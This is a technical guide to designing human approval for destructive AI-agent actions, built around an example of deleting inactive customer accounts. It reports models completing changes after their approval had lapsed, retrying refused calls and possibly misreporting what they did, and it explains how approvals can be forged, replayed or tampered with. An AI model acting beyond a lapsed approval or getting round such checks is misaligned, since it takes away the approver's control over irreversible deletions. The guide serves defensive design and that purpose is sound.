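If Dana refuses the deletion because A-1412 still pays every year, the model needs that reason to propose a better call. OpenAI's library lets the application send the model a message with the refusal. TanStack's *Tool Approval*, from another agent library's documentation, describes a similar feature that returns the reason to the model as the result of the failed call.

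A model may also retry a refused call. The AI SDK's documentation suggests instructing the model not to do this, but the model may not comply. OpenAI's `alwaysReject` option blocks the tool in code for the rest of the run. This is more reliable, but it would also block a corrected call that leaves out A-1412.

Closing a prompt without answering isn't the same as refusing, so TanStack has a separate `cancel` action that abandons the pause without giving the model an answer. *Tool Approval*, from the backend hosting company Convex, describes what happens when a user ignores a prompt and starts a new request. The model gets an automatic refusal, but the approval request stays pending in storage. A late click on the old prompt could then approve a deletion that the model had treated as refused.

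Some systems let the approver edit a call's arguments instead of refusing it. In TanStack, the approver's `editedArgs` replace all of the model's arguments, and the library checks them against the tool's schema. Suppose the original call had the filter "no login for 365 days" and `never_logged_in` set to `exclude`. Dana changes the limit to 730 days, and the application sends only the new filter. Without `never_logged_in`, the server might use a default that includes people who signed up last week. The edit form should start with all the original values and send back every argument, edited or not.

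An edited call also needs a new preview, because the list Dana saw came from the old filter. The safest order is to edit, repeat the dry run, and then approve.

### What a tag proves to a server

A tool server usually receives only an ordinary request to run `delete_accounts`, without the tag. Even if the client added a field to report the approval, the field would show only that some program with the client's credential had filled it in.

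A client can fill in such a field without asking anyone. In one example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a loop automatically approves every held call. A sample for the AI SDK does the same and gives the reason as "User confirmed the file can be deleted". Both samples probably leave out the confirmation prompt to keep the code short, but their tags look the same as those from a program that did ask the user.

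Web chats have the same problem inside the client. The approval prompt appears in the user's browser, while a backend on the company's computers runs the model and often the tools. In the AI SDK's standard setup, the backend stores nothing between requests. The browser sends the full message history each time, and the backend reads the held call and the tag from it, so anyone who controls the browser can forge both. The library checks the arguments against the tool's schema and applies the approval rule again, but according to its documentation, a forged approval with valid arguments can still get through.

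TanStack's backend rebuilds the list of held calls from the history, requires one answer to each, and validates all of them before it runs anything. But *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* states that the history "is validated but remains client-provided input". In this mode, the library doesn't protect against someone resending an old approval.

Users who are allowed to approve a deletion gain little by forging their own approval. Forgery matters more when someone else must approve, or when a malicious browser extension can edit the history. Forgery also lets a user who is only allowed to chat with the agent insert a call that the model never proposed.

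One defence is for the backend to sign each approval request. The AI SDK has an optional, experimental setting that signs the tool's name, the call's identifier and the arguments with HMAC. The signature proves that the backend issued the request, but the browser still supplies the `approved` value.

A stronger defence is to store the pending request on the backend and check the tag against it. For `delete_accounts`, this takes four steps:

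1. The backend stores the call under an identifier, with its arguments, its preview and the people who may approve it.
2. It sends the browser the identifier and the details for the prompt.
3. The browser returns only the identifier and the decision.
4. The backend checks who is logged in, changes the request from "pending" to "approved" in one atomic step, and runs the arguments from its own store.

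The three designs respond differently to a dishonest browser:

| What the browser sends | History only | Signed request | Stored request |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved call that the model never made | The tool runs if the arguments are valid | The backend refuses | The backend refuses |
| A real request with the filter changed to 90 days | The tool runs | The backend refuses | The backend uses the stored 365-day filter |
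| The same approval again | The tool may run again | The tool may run again | The backend refuses |
| An approval that a script sends from Dana's logged-in browser | The tool runs | The tool runs | The tool runs |

Only a fresh login or a separate device helps with the last case.

TanStack offers optional storage. When it is enabled, according to *Chat Persistence*, the library checks each answer against the requests it has recorded instead of rebuilding them from the browser's history. It marks a request as answered only once the resumed run reaches a successful stopping point. If the program crashed after deleting the accounts but before that point, the request could still be pending, and the same answer might run the tool again. A tool that pays invoices therefore needs its own atomic check before it acts.

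Convex also stores the request along with the decision. Its sample function for recording a decision takes the identifier and a yes or no, but doesn't check who is calling it. Unless developers who copy it add that check, any user who can call the function and knows the identifier could approve the request.

### Elicitation since July 2026

An approval tag leaves the client to decide whether to prompt the user, but with elicitation the server makes that decision, writes the question and checks the answer. The client still receives the question even if its user has turned off ordinary prompts.

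Before the MCP revision of 28 July 2026, the server sent its question as a new request while the original call stayed open. This was awkward for companies that run many copies of a server, because the answer had to reach the waiting copy. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server returns the question and ends the call, so no copy has to wait.

For `delete_accounts`, the exchange has five steps:

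1. The client sends the call with request number 1. The request also declares that the client supports elicitation.
2. The server carries out a dry run, finds 14 accounts and returns this result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
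          "message": "Permanently delete 14 accounts and 31 support tickets?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "confirmed": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
            },
            "required": ["confirmed"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "an encrypted string"
  }
}
```

3. The client shows the question and the name of the server that asked it.
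4. After the user answers, the client repeats the call with a new request number. It adds the answer and returns `requestState` exactly as it received it:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_accounts",
    "arguments": {
      "filter": "no login for 365 days",
      "never_logged_in": "exclude"
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_delete": {
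        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "confirmed": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "the same encrypted string"
  }
}
```

5. The server checks the state and the answer, deletes the accounts and returns an ordinary result.

For brevity, both messages omit the metadata that every request must carry, such as the protocol version.

The server has to check that the answer contains `"action": "accept"` and that `confirmed` is true. `accept` means only that the user submitted the form, which they can do without ticking the box. `confirmed` should default to false, because clients that support defaults fill them in before the user sees the form.

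The form can also let the user keep some of the accounts. MCP allows a field for selecting several items from a list, so the server could list all 14 accounts and delete only the ones the user selects. It would first have to check that each returned identifier was on the original list.

As with an approval tag, the server can't verify that the client showed the question to a user. For example, the MCP Python library's sample client has a function that accepts every question and returns a fixed answer without showing the question to anyone.

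### Rules for requestState

The server doesn't have to store anything between the two calls, because `requestState` can carry what it needs. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) recommends including only what the server can't safely recompute from the original arguments. For `delete_accounts`, that includes the 14 identifiers, since the same filter might match different accounts a few minutes later. A list of 14,000 identifiers would be too long to send back and forth, so the server should store it and put only a reference to it in `requestState`.

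The client must not read or change this string, but a malicious one can. In an example from Körbächer, the server's state records step 1 of deleting files a, b and c. The client changes this to step 2 and replaces the file names with the name of a system file. If the server trusts the state, it skips the question and deletes a file that nobody approved. Encoding the string in base64, a common way to write data as plain text, doesn't prevent this, because anyone can decode and rewrite it.

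For state like this, MCP requires an integrity check and recommends three more checks to limit reuse:

| What the state contains | When the server refuses it |
|---|---|
| An integrity check over the whole string | Someone has changed it |
| The logged-in user | A different user sends it |
| A short expiry time | The answer arrives too late |
| A digest of the request | The repeated call has a different tool or filter |

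The specification warns that these measures "do not by themselves guarantee single-use". If a client sends the same approved payment twice before the expiry time, all four checks pass both times. A server that must act only once also has to record a nonce in a shared store, as it would for an approval token. Only tools that could cause harm by running twice need this storage.

The MCP Python library's high-level server performs all four checks by default. The default time limit for each question is 600 seconds, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a page in the library's documentation. The library can check the user only if it handles the login itself or the developer supplies the user's identity. Its low-level server does not protect the state until a developer turns protection on.

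The library's built-in way of asking questions also ties each answer to the exact question. If the question's text has changed when the answer arrives, the server sends the new question. This could help with `delete_accounts`. If one of the 14 customers logs in while the prompt is open, the server would send a question about 13 accounts instead of accepting an answer about 14. But a question that contains the current time would change on every attempt, so the user could never complete the deletion. The library's client gives up after 10 rounds by default.

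By default, each copy of a Python server creates its own encryption key, so a repeated call fails if it reaches another copy, as with Zscaler's tokens. Here, though, companies that run several copies can give them a shared key. Every failed check returns the same error message, to avoid helping an attacker, so developers have to look in the server's log for the cause.

### Zscaler's prompts and clients that can't ask

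Zscaler uses elicitation for deletions whenever the client supports it. The prompt names the resource and offers two choices, delete and cancel. If the user chooses anything but delete, or the exchange fails, the server doesn't contact Zscaler's systems.

Zscaler prefers collecting the decision in the client to using its approval token because the client fills in the approval. A model that an attacker has misled could use the token itself. With client approval, it can still start the deletion, but it can't answer the approval question. The encrypted state also works across several copies of the server if they share a key.

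MCP doesn't allow a server to send an elicitation request to a client that hasn't declared support for it, so Zscaler's server uses the token for those clients. This keeps older clients working, but it also lets the caller choose the path. A script with the right credential could leave out the declaration and receive a token, so the deletion is only as safe as the token path.

Körbächer recommends cleanly refusing a destructive action when the client can't complete the exchange. That is the better default for `delete_accounts`. If users of older clients still need the tool, the server can reply with a link to an approval page like the one in WorkOS's tutorial.

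The server must also distinguish between a client that doesn't support elicitation and an unexpected error. Before version 0.15.0, Zscaler's server fell back on the token if an error kept it from checking whether the client could show prompts. Since that version, an unexpected error stops the deletion.

Versions of MCP before July 2026 have no `input_required` result, so a Python server that returns one to a client using those versions causes an error. The server should check the protocol version first.

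Elicitation also sends the question to whoever is using the client, who is the employee in the running example. The server has to check that person's rights before it asks, and send the request to Dana by another route.

For decisions that need a login, MCP has a second kind of elicitation, URL mode, in which the client asks the user for permission to open a web page. The server's page can require a fresh login and show the full preview. In this mode, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the link, so the server must check its own records to find out whether the user approved the deletion on the page. MCP also forbids links that log the user in automatically, because a malicious client could open one and act as that user.

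### What the prompt must show

Ordinary code should build the approval prompt from the actual call and its preview. If the model writes the prompt, it can describe one action and request another, either by mistake or because it has been manipulated. The model's explanation may still be useful, but it should appear below the call and preview, labeled as written by the agent.

Many sample approval prompts leave out details of the call that the user is approving. OpenAI's sample shows the tool's name and arguments, which is a reasonable start. The AI SDK's sample page is for a tool that can run any command, but it shows only an optional reason and Approve and Deny buttons, not the command itself. One of TanStack's samples displays "Approval required: tool_call". Developers need to add the missing details before using either of these two samples.

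For `delete_accounts`, the prompt should show:

| Information | Where the code gets it |
|---|---|
| The name of the server, and that it holds production data | The client's connection settings |
| Who made the request, and in what words | The login and the chat history |
| "Last login before 2025-10-07 09:30 UTC", excluding accounts that have never logged in | The preview |
| The number of accounts, 14, and a list of all of them | The preview |
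| The 31 support tickets that the server will also delete | The preview |
| That nobody can undo the deletion | The preview |
| That the dry run didn't cover subscriptions at the billing provider | The preview |
| When the server made the preview, and when the approval expires | The server's clock |

The prompt should quote the employee's request. The request has no time limit, so the quote shows Dana that the agent chose 365 days. In an elicitation prompt, the client has to add the quote to the server's question because the server doesn't have the chat history.

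The example preview lists only identifiers. The server should add each customer's name, last login and payment status, or Dana will have to look up 14 accounts to find the one that still pays.

The buttons should name the action, as in "Delete 14 accounts" and "Keep all accounts". Pressing Enter shouldn't select the deletion. The user should also have a field for giving a reason, so that the model can take it into account after a refusal.

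Customer names need cleaning before the prompt displays them, because outsiders wrote them. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* gives the example of a hidden character that reverses the direction of the text after it, so the name on screen differs from the name in the data. The code should remove such characters and always show the account's identifier next to the name.

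## Checking the approval again when the action runs

Dana may press "Delete 14 accounts" an hour after the server made the preview, and a batch job may not start the deletion until the evening. By then, the arguments she approved may select different accounts. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examines it in language-model agents.

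### How the same call comes to do something else

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives five ways in which an approved call can change its effect. Here is an example of each:

| Cause | What the approver accepted | What changes before the call runs |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that the server evaluates again | Delete accounts with "no login for 365 days" | Another account passes the 365-day mark |
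| An alias | Send an email to `all-customers` | A colleague adds 200 addresses to the list |
| A default | Create a calendar invitation, with no calendar named | An administrator makes the company-wide calendar the default |
| A moving pointer | Publish the report labelled `latest` | Someone saves a newer report under that label |
| Other changes in the data | Refund whatever remains on an order | A late payment raises the remaining amount |

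The agent changes no argument in any of these cases, so a digest of the arguments still matches.

Released products have had this fault. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for problems, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In five of them, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. For example, after a user approved the command `sh ./script.sh`, OpenClaw would still run it even if someone had since rewritten the script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the prompt had hidden. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they can't be used to estimate how common the fault is.

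Developers can prevent some of these changes by replacing each vague reference with an exact one at the preview. If the server evaluates "no login for 365 days" again at 10:15, it also matches customers who last logged in between 09:30 and 10:15 on that day a year ago. If the deletion instead uses the exact filter from the example preview, "last login before 2025-10-07 09:30 UTC", no more customers match just because time has passed. But the exact date doesn't exclude old accounts that a colleague imports from another system in the meantime. In the ICML paper's tests, approving the resolved arguments worked well where possible, but it was possible in only 49.0% of cases, and it still let through some unsafe effects caused by moving pointers and defaults.

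### The approved list as an upper limit

Just before the deletion, the server can repeat the lookup and compare the result with the list Dana approved. It then needs a rule for what to do if they differ. One option is snapshot locking, where the server refuses the deletion if anything has changed. Another is the subset rule, where it goes ahead as long as every item in the new result is on the approved list.

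| Accounts that match at commit | Snapshot locking | Subset rule |
|---|---|---|
| The same 14 | Delete 14 | Delete 14 |
| 13, because one customer has logged in | Refuse | Delete 13 |
| 15, because a colleague imported an old account | Refuse | Refuse |
| 14, because one customer has logged in and a colleague imported an old account | Refuse | Refuse |

The last row shows why the server has to compare identifiers. If it compared only the counts, it would delete an account that Dana never saw.

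The subset rule suits `delete_accounts` better. Dana approved deleting all 13 remaining accounts, and the customer who came back keeps theirs. The server could skip the lookup and delete the 14 stored identifiers, but then it would delete the returning customer's account too. The server should delete an account only if it's on the approved list and still matches the condition.

Doing less than the approver accepted isn't always safe, though. If the approved action moves money from one account to another, the server mustn't make the withdrawal without the deposit. Developers also have to define what "less" means for each tool. A refund of $80 falls within an approved refund of $100, but a contract with a clause missing isn't a smaller version of the approved contract.

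The ICML paper tests the subset rule with a program called EffectGuard, which sits between the agent and its tools. EffectGuard does a dry run of each risky action, asks the user to approve the resulting effect, and checks just before execution that the real effect still lies within the approved one. In the test, language models proposed 1,377 valid tool calls across four domains, each with four interface designs. When users approved a tool, a session or a set of arguments, 7.8% of the proposals ended in an unsafe effect broader than the approved one. With EffectGuard, none did. Snapshot locking also prevented all of these unsafe effects, but it refused harmless changes too, which EffectGuard did not.

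Approvals had far more opportunities to go stale when calls used references that the server resolves later, such as filters and labels, than when the calls named specific records. This is another reason for the agent to preview with a filter and then delete by identifier.

The researchers built the four domains for the test and controlled what changed in them, so 7.8% isn't an estimate of how often approvals go stale in ordinary use. EffectGuard's perfect score also depends on dry runs that show the whole effect. The preview for `delete_accounts` leaves out the subscriptions at the billing provider, so a comparison can't detect changes to them.

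### When the permission itself lapses

An approval can go stale even if no account changes. Dana might withdraw it, or move to a job with no authority over customer accounts. *Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, points out that permission for a whole session also goes stale when the company's policy changes or the agent starts sending data somewhere else.

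Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, under which five conditions must hold at the moment the action takes effect. For `delete_accounts`, they might look like this:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The approval is live | Dana hasn't withdrawn it, and it hasn't expired |
| The facts behind it are current | The accounts are still inactive |
| Earlier steps have finished | The export of the customers' invoices is complete |
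| It covers this exact action | The server is about to delete accounts on the approved list |
| The agent's run is still valid | Nobody has cancelled the run |

All five conditions also have to hold for the same approval. Suppose Dana approves a change to a record at version 7. The record moves to version 8, and she approves the change again, then withdraws the second approval. A server that checks the conditions separately finds a live approval (the first) and an approval for the current version (the second), so it makes the change even though no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in cases constructed for the study, not in the 17 advisories.

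A developer might rely on the agent itself to notice such changes. In one countermeasure from *Mind the Gap*, a model rewrites the user's request so that the agent confirms the current state immediately before acting. Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest how far a developer can rely on the agent. Five models were given 18 tasks and a system prompt that allowed them to make changes only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. In 36 runs per model, the approval or one of those conditions was due to change partway through.

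| Model | Unauthorized completions with no notice | With a notice | With a tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The notice worked very well for these two models. The status tool helped only when the model used it, which GPT did in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12. The tasks were synthetic and each ran once per condition, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

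The code that carries out the action has to recheck the approval, because the model can't react to a change that comes after its last turn. LangChain, a widely used agent library, pauses for approval after the model has written the call, then runs the call without checking the approval or the data again. In 23 runs, the basis for the approval no longer held by the end of that pause, but all 28 pending writes still went through. Santos-Grueiro's added check refused all 28 in matching runs.

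### Rechecking and acting in one step

If the server checks the accounts and then deletes them in a separate step, a customer can log in between the two. When the approvals and the accounts are in the same database, a transaction removes this gap. A transaction is a group of operations that the database either completes in full or undoes in full. In PostgreSQL, the last step of `delete_accounts` could be:

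```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE approvals SET status = 'used'
WHERE id = :approval_id
  AND status = 'approved' AND expires_at > now();

SELECT id FROM accounts
WHERE last_login < :approved_cutoff
FOR UPDATE;

DELETE FROM accounts WHERE id = ANY(:ids_just_read);

COMMIT;
```

1. The `UPDATE` has to change exactly one row. If it changes none, the approval has expired, or someone has used or withdrawn it, and the server cancels the transaction.
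2. The `SELECT` finds the accounts that match now and locks them, so a login that would update one of them has to wait. The server compares their identifiers with Dana's list and cancels the transaction if any of them is new.
3. The `DELETE` uses the identifiers that the server has just read. If it used the filter again, it could catch an account that began to match a moment earlier.
4. The `COMMIT` makes the deletion and the use of the approval permanent together. If the server crashes before this point, the database undoes both, and Dana's approval remains usable.

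The server should compare the 31 support tickets by identifier in the second step too, because a new ticket from one of the 14 customers may well be a reason to keep the account.

Cancelling the transaction also makes the approval usable again, so the agent could keep retrying until the data matched. To prevent this, the server should mark the approval as stale in a separate transaction after a failed comparison. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agents, recommends stopping, reporting the reason and current state, and proposing a new approval. It warns developers to "never silently stretch the old approval". Dana would get a new preview with the added account highlighted, and the deletion would wait if she were away.

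Many outside services don't let a caller run its own check inside their transactions. Some accept a version number instead, often through a standard web header named `If-Match`:

```http
DELETE /accounts/A-1009
If-Match: "7"
```

The service deletes the account only if the record is still at version 7, the version in the preview. It checks and deletes in one step, so nobody can change the record in between.

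A version check can refuse an action that is still safe, because any change to the record raises the version number. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent may put into use because it has passed validation. An entry in the audit log raises the snapshot's version but leaves it valid. A failed validation also raises the version, but makes the snapshot unsafe to use. A version check refuses in both cases, while a check of the relevant fact, whether the snapshot is still valid, refuses only after the failed validation. For `delete_accounts`, a version check would stop the deletion if a colleague had corrected a customer's postcode since the approval.

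Version checks can also block part of an approved batch. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models proposed two changes to the same ticket at once, and the approver accepted both at version 7. The first change raised the version to 8, so the protected server refused the second. An approver who has read both changes together may find that refusal pointless, so a batch of changes to one record should be a single action with one version check.

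A matching version doesn't show that the approval is still valid. When Santos-Grueiro put the approvals and the tickets in separate services, `If-Match` let changes through after the approver had withdrawn permission. A client that checked both services first caught earlier withdrawals but missed one that came between its check and the write. A reservation, which is a very short-lived approval token, stopped the change in both cases. The approval service issues the token for one exact change at one version, and the ticket service uses it up in the same transaction as the change.

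Once the approval service has issued a reservation, the change can go ahead until the reservation expires, even if the approval is withdrawn. A shorter time limit on reservations reduces this period, but the change has to finish within the limit. In a test on one desktop computer, with sixteen workers changing different records, almost no changes finished when the limit was 100 milliseconds, compared with about 99% when it was one second.

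### Comparing the result before it becomes permanent

All of these checks assume that the server can predict what the action will do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe a system called EffectMatch that examines what the action has actually done, while the database can still undo it. In their example, the application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", but a trigger also adds a notification to another table. The call succeeds, and a check of the invoice alone would find nothing wrong. EffectMatch handles it as follows:

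1. The application states in advance every change that the action may leave behind. Here that is one change to one invoice.
2. EffectMatch checks that the approval is current and marks it as used.
3. It runs the command in a transaction and keeps the transaction open. Triggers of its own record each write to the tables it watches, including writes that other triggers cause.
4. It compares the recorded changes with the approved ones. The notification isn't among them, so EffectMatch cancels the transaction and the invoice remains "pending".
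5. It stores this decision, and later steps such as reconciling the accounts have to read it before they start.

The researchers tested this on 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. They worked out the correct result of each task from the request before anything ran, then left out, repeated, altered or added changes. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 incorrect ones. A simpler rule, which discarded the work only if a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 incorrect results. In three database tasks with hidden triggers, EffectMatch rejected all 27 incorrect results, while a system that checked the submitted SQL accepted them because the SQL itself was fine.

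A larger test on 206 tasks also had no errors, but its "approved" result was a saved copy of an earlier correct run. This shows that EffectMatch can enforce a correct approval. Somebody still has to write that approval, which may be the hard part for many tasks. For `delete_accounts`, most of the approval could come from the 14 accounts and 31 tickets in the dry run. If the dry run had missed a trigger, EffectMatch would block the deletion instead of letting the extra change through.

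EffectMatch requires the actual changes to equal the approved ones, so it would also block the deletion of 13 accounts when Dana had approved 14. A developer who wants the subset rule would first have to work out which 13 accounts to delete and have the application approve that smaller result.

Zhang and colleagues found that holding and comparing the result added about 1 millisecond to a typical task on a local machine. Checking that nothing in the database could cause unwatched changes took longer, raising the time for one PostgreSQL operation from about 13 to 29 milliseconds. EffectMatch also locks every table it watches until the transaction ends, which could delay other users of a busy database. It works only with a restricted PostgreSQL setup in which the operator has registered the tables, triggers and functions involved.

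An email or a bank transfer can't wait in an open transaction. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an external effect as committed when the agent's system dispatches it, so any check that could prevent it has to run before then. After dispatch, EffectMatch can only read the result back. In a test on GitHub, it detected all 40 cases in which an issue's title didn't match the approved one and blocked the next step, but the wrong title stayed in place.

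### When no reply arrives

Suppose Dana approves a $100 refund, and the billing provider doesn't reply within 30 seconds. The server should send the request again if it never arrived, but if only the reply got lost, a second request could pay the customer twice.

Some actions are idempotent, meaning they are safe to repeat. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives moving a calendar event and cancelling an order as examples. Creating an event, adding an item to a cart and sending an email aren't idempotent.

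For a payment, the server can use an idempotency key, as CapLease does. It stores the key with the approval before the first attempt and sends the same key with every retry. A provider that supports such keys keeps each one with its request and result, and looks it up before doing anything else:

| Request | Key | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $100 | K1 | Pays $100, but the reply gets lost |
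| Refund $100, sent again | K1 | Returns the stored result and pays nothing |
| Refund $120 | K1 | Refuses, because K1 belongs to a different request |
| Refund $100, sent again with a new key | K2 | Pays another $100 |

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to agents' actions, so an exact retry gets the stored receipt and a conflicting one is refused.

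The last row shows what happens if a developer creates a new key for every attempt, or lets the model write the key. If the key is computed only from the arguments, two separate refunds of $100 to the same customer would look like one. Tying the key to the approval avoids both problems. Developers should also check how long the provider keeps keys, since a retry after that would count as a new payment.

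If the provider doesn't support such keys, the server should look for the refund before it tries again. Finding the refund shows that the first request worked, but not finding it doesn't prove that the request failed, because the request may still be in progress or the server may be reading an out-of-date copy of the data. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) therefore aims for either a single effect or certified proof that there was none.

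When neither is available, the system should report the result as "unknown". EffectMatch records this as a separate outcome, blocks any step that depends on it and doesn't resend the request. Another attempt needs a new approval. The system should also tell the model that the outcome is unknown, because a model that sees only "error" may retry. These precautions can delay work even when the data is correct. In 90 test runs, Zhang and colleagues stopped the program after it had saved the correct data but before it had recorded its decision, and all later steps had to wait for someone to reconcile the records.

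Agent programs can also repeat a call that the model issued only once. *acrfence preventing semantic rollback attacks in agent checkpoint restore*, an article for developers, lists reports of LangGraph running tools again after a pause and of CrewAI running whole workflows twice, which sent repeated emails. An approval step adds this kind of pause. The Go agent package mast guards against repeats by using the agent's session log. If the log contains a call and its result, the call has finished and the package can return that result. If the result is missing, the call may already have taken effect, so the package blocks it instead of silently running it again.

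When a client resends an approved call, the server should first look for a stored result and recheck the approval only if there is none. Suppose the server deletes the 14 accounts, but the reply gets lost and the client sends the call again. If the server checks the approval first, it will refuse the call because the approval has already been used, and the agent may tell the employee that the deletion failed. mast looks for a stored result first so that nobody has to approve a change that has already happened.

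## Recording approvals for auditors and for the agent

mast can recognise a repeated call only because it stored the result of the first one. People need stored evidence too. Suppose Dana approves the deletion in October, and in November the owner of A-1412, the customer who still pays, asks what happened to the account. An auditor searches the call log and finds one line:

```
2026-10-07T09:31:31Z tool=delete_accounts filter="no login for 365 days" approved=true status=ok
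```

The line doesn't show who decided. `approved=true` could come from Dana's click, a saved rule, a script, or a confirm field that the model filled in. The line also doesn't show what Dana saw, such as whether her prompt showed that A-1412 still pays, or which version of the action ran. The filter or the accounts it matches may have changed after she approved. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that an entry such as "Alice approved" leaves out which company policy applied at the time.

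Many logs contain even less. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that replayed existing agent runs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for such rules the program could only flag risky types of action.

### Seven events to log

An approval record is the stored account of what the agent proposed, what the approver saw and decided, and what the server did. It works best as seven separate events:

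| Event | Written by | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Client | Requester and request, agent version, server, tool, arguments |
| Preview | Server | Exact condition, items affected, effects not simulated |
| Display | Approval page | Who opened it, what it contained, version of the page |
| Decision | Approval service | Approver, login, answer, reason, scope, expiry, policy version |
| Token use | Server | Token's identifier, digest of the arguments, accepted or refused |
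| Commit | Server | The items that the server is about to change |
| Outcome | Server | Succeeded, failed or unknown, and the actual changes |

Each event needs its own record because the process can stop after any of them. An approver may never open the preview, or Dana may approve a call that the agent never makes. The server may also accept the token and then refuse the call because the accounts have changed. The control-room assistant for the Greek power grid also logs token use and completion separately.

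The gap between commit and outcome matters most after a crash. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's tool calls against a written policy. It records a "dispatch reservation" before it runs a tool and the outcome afterwards. If the program finds a reservation with no known outcome, it treats a single-use action as already used and doesn't retry it automatically. For `delete_accounts`, the server should write the commit event over a separate database connection so that rolling back the deletion doesn't also erase the event.

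The model shouldn't write any of these events. Shah and Kathrotia have ordinary code write them because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They also store the events where the agent can't edit them.

Here is a complete record for one deletion, with the digests shortened to four characters:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "approval-71",
  "events": [
    {
      "event": "proposal", "time": "2026-10-07T09:29:58Z",
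      "requested_by": "employee-208",
      "request": "Get rid of unused customer accounts",
      "agent": "support-agent 4.2", "server": "customers-production",
      "tool": "delete_accounts",
      "arguments": {
        "filter": "no login for 365 days", "never_logged_in": "exclude"
      },
      "arguments_digest": "a41f"
    },
    {
      "event": "preview", "time": "2026-10-07T09:30:00Z",
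      "condition": "last login before 2025-10-07 09:30 UTC",
      "accounts": 14, "support_tickets": 31,
      "not_simulated": ["subscriptions at the billing provider"],
      "full_preview": "store/preview-71", "preview_digest": "c90e"
    },
    {
      "event": "display", "time": "2026-10-07T09:30:20Z",
      "shown_to": "dana", "page_version": 12,
      "columns": ["account_id"], "rows": 14,
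      "preview_digest": "c90e", "display_digest": "7b2d"
    },
    {
      "event": "decision", "time": "2026-10-07T09:31:00Z",
      "decided_by": "dana", "login": "passkey at 09:30:15",
      "source": "person", "decision": "approve",
      "reason": "Inactive for a year",
      "scope": "one use", "expires": "2026-10-07T09:36:00Z",
      "policy_version": 9,
      "arguments_digest": "a41f", "display_digest": "7b2d"
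    },
    {
      "event": "token_use", "time": "2026-10-07T09:31:30Z",
      "token_id": "t-5820", "arguments_digest": "a41f",
      "result": "accepted"
    },
    {
      "event": "commit", "time": "2026-10-07T09:31:30Z",
      "accounts_to_delete": 13, "account_list": "store/commit-71",
      "kept": { "A-1203": "logged in at 09:31:12" }
    },
    {
      "event": "outcome", "time": "2026-10-07T09:31:31Z",
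      "status": "succeeded",
      "deleted": { "accounts": 13, "support_tickets": 29 },
      "read_back": true, "result_for_agent": "store/result-71"
    }
  ]
}
```

The auditor can now answer the customer's question. Dana approved this deletion herself, for one use, and the digest `a41f` shows that the server ran the arguments she approved. But the only entry under `columns` is `account_id`, so her page listed A-1412 without showing that its owner still pays. The company should fix the page, or the next approver will probably make the same mistake.

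The `read_back` field records that the server read the data again after the deletion. In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) include this step in the design they use for a business system with 85 tools. Their system also saves a copy of the arguments before it asks for approval, so the log can't end up with only a later version of them.

### Secrets and retention

A record this detailed contains customer data and could contain passwords. The log should hold a token's identifier, never the token, because anyone who read an unused token in the log could try to use it. OpenAI advises companies to treat tool arguments and outputs as sensitive, and to remove secrets at the point where they collect the logs.

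Replacing an account number with an ordinary digest doesn't hide it. If account numbers are the letter A followed by four digits, there are only 10,000 of them, and anyone can hash them all and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest a keyed hash, such as HMAC, for fixed identifiers. The full text goes in a separate store with encryption or access controls, so the example record holds references such as `store/preview-71` instead of the 14 account numbers.

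The separate store also helps with retention, because the record of a deletion can preserve the customer data that the company meant to delete. The company can later erase the text from the store and keep the short events, which still show who approved what and when. The request and the reason may also contain personal details, so a production system should move them to the store too.

The company's legal duties should determine how long it keeps the events, but the technical minimum is much longer than a token's lifetime. Chio can discard its record of a used token after an hour, while a customer may not notice a missing account for a year. Shah and Kathrotia add that if an agent with long-term memory saves something from a conversation, the company should keep that part of the conversation for as long as the memory exists, so that an auditor can trace the memory.

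### Hash chains

An auditor also needs to know whether someone has edited the record. In a hash chain, each event's digest includes the digest of the event before it:

```
h(0) = a fixed starting value
h(n) = SHA-256( h(n-1) || canonical(event n) )
```

Suppose a developer wants to blame Dana and adds `payment_status` to the `columns` field of event 3, the display event. Then h(3) to h(7) all change and no longer match the stored digests.

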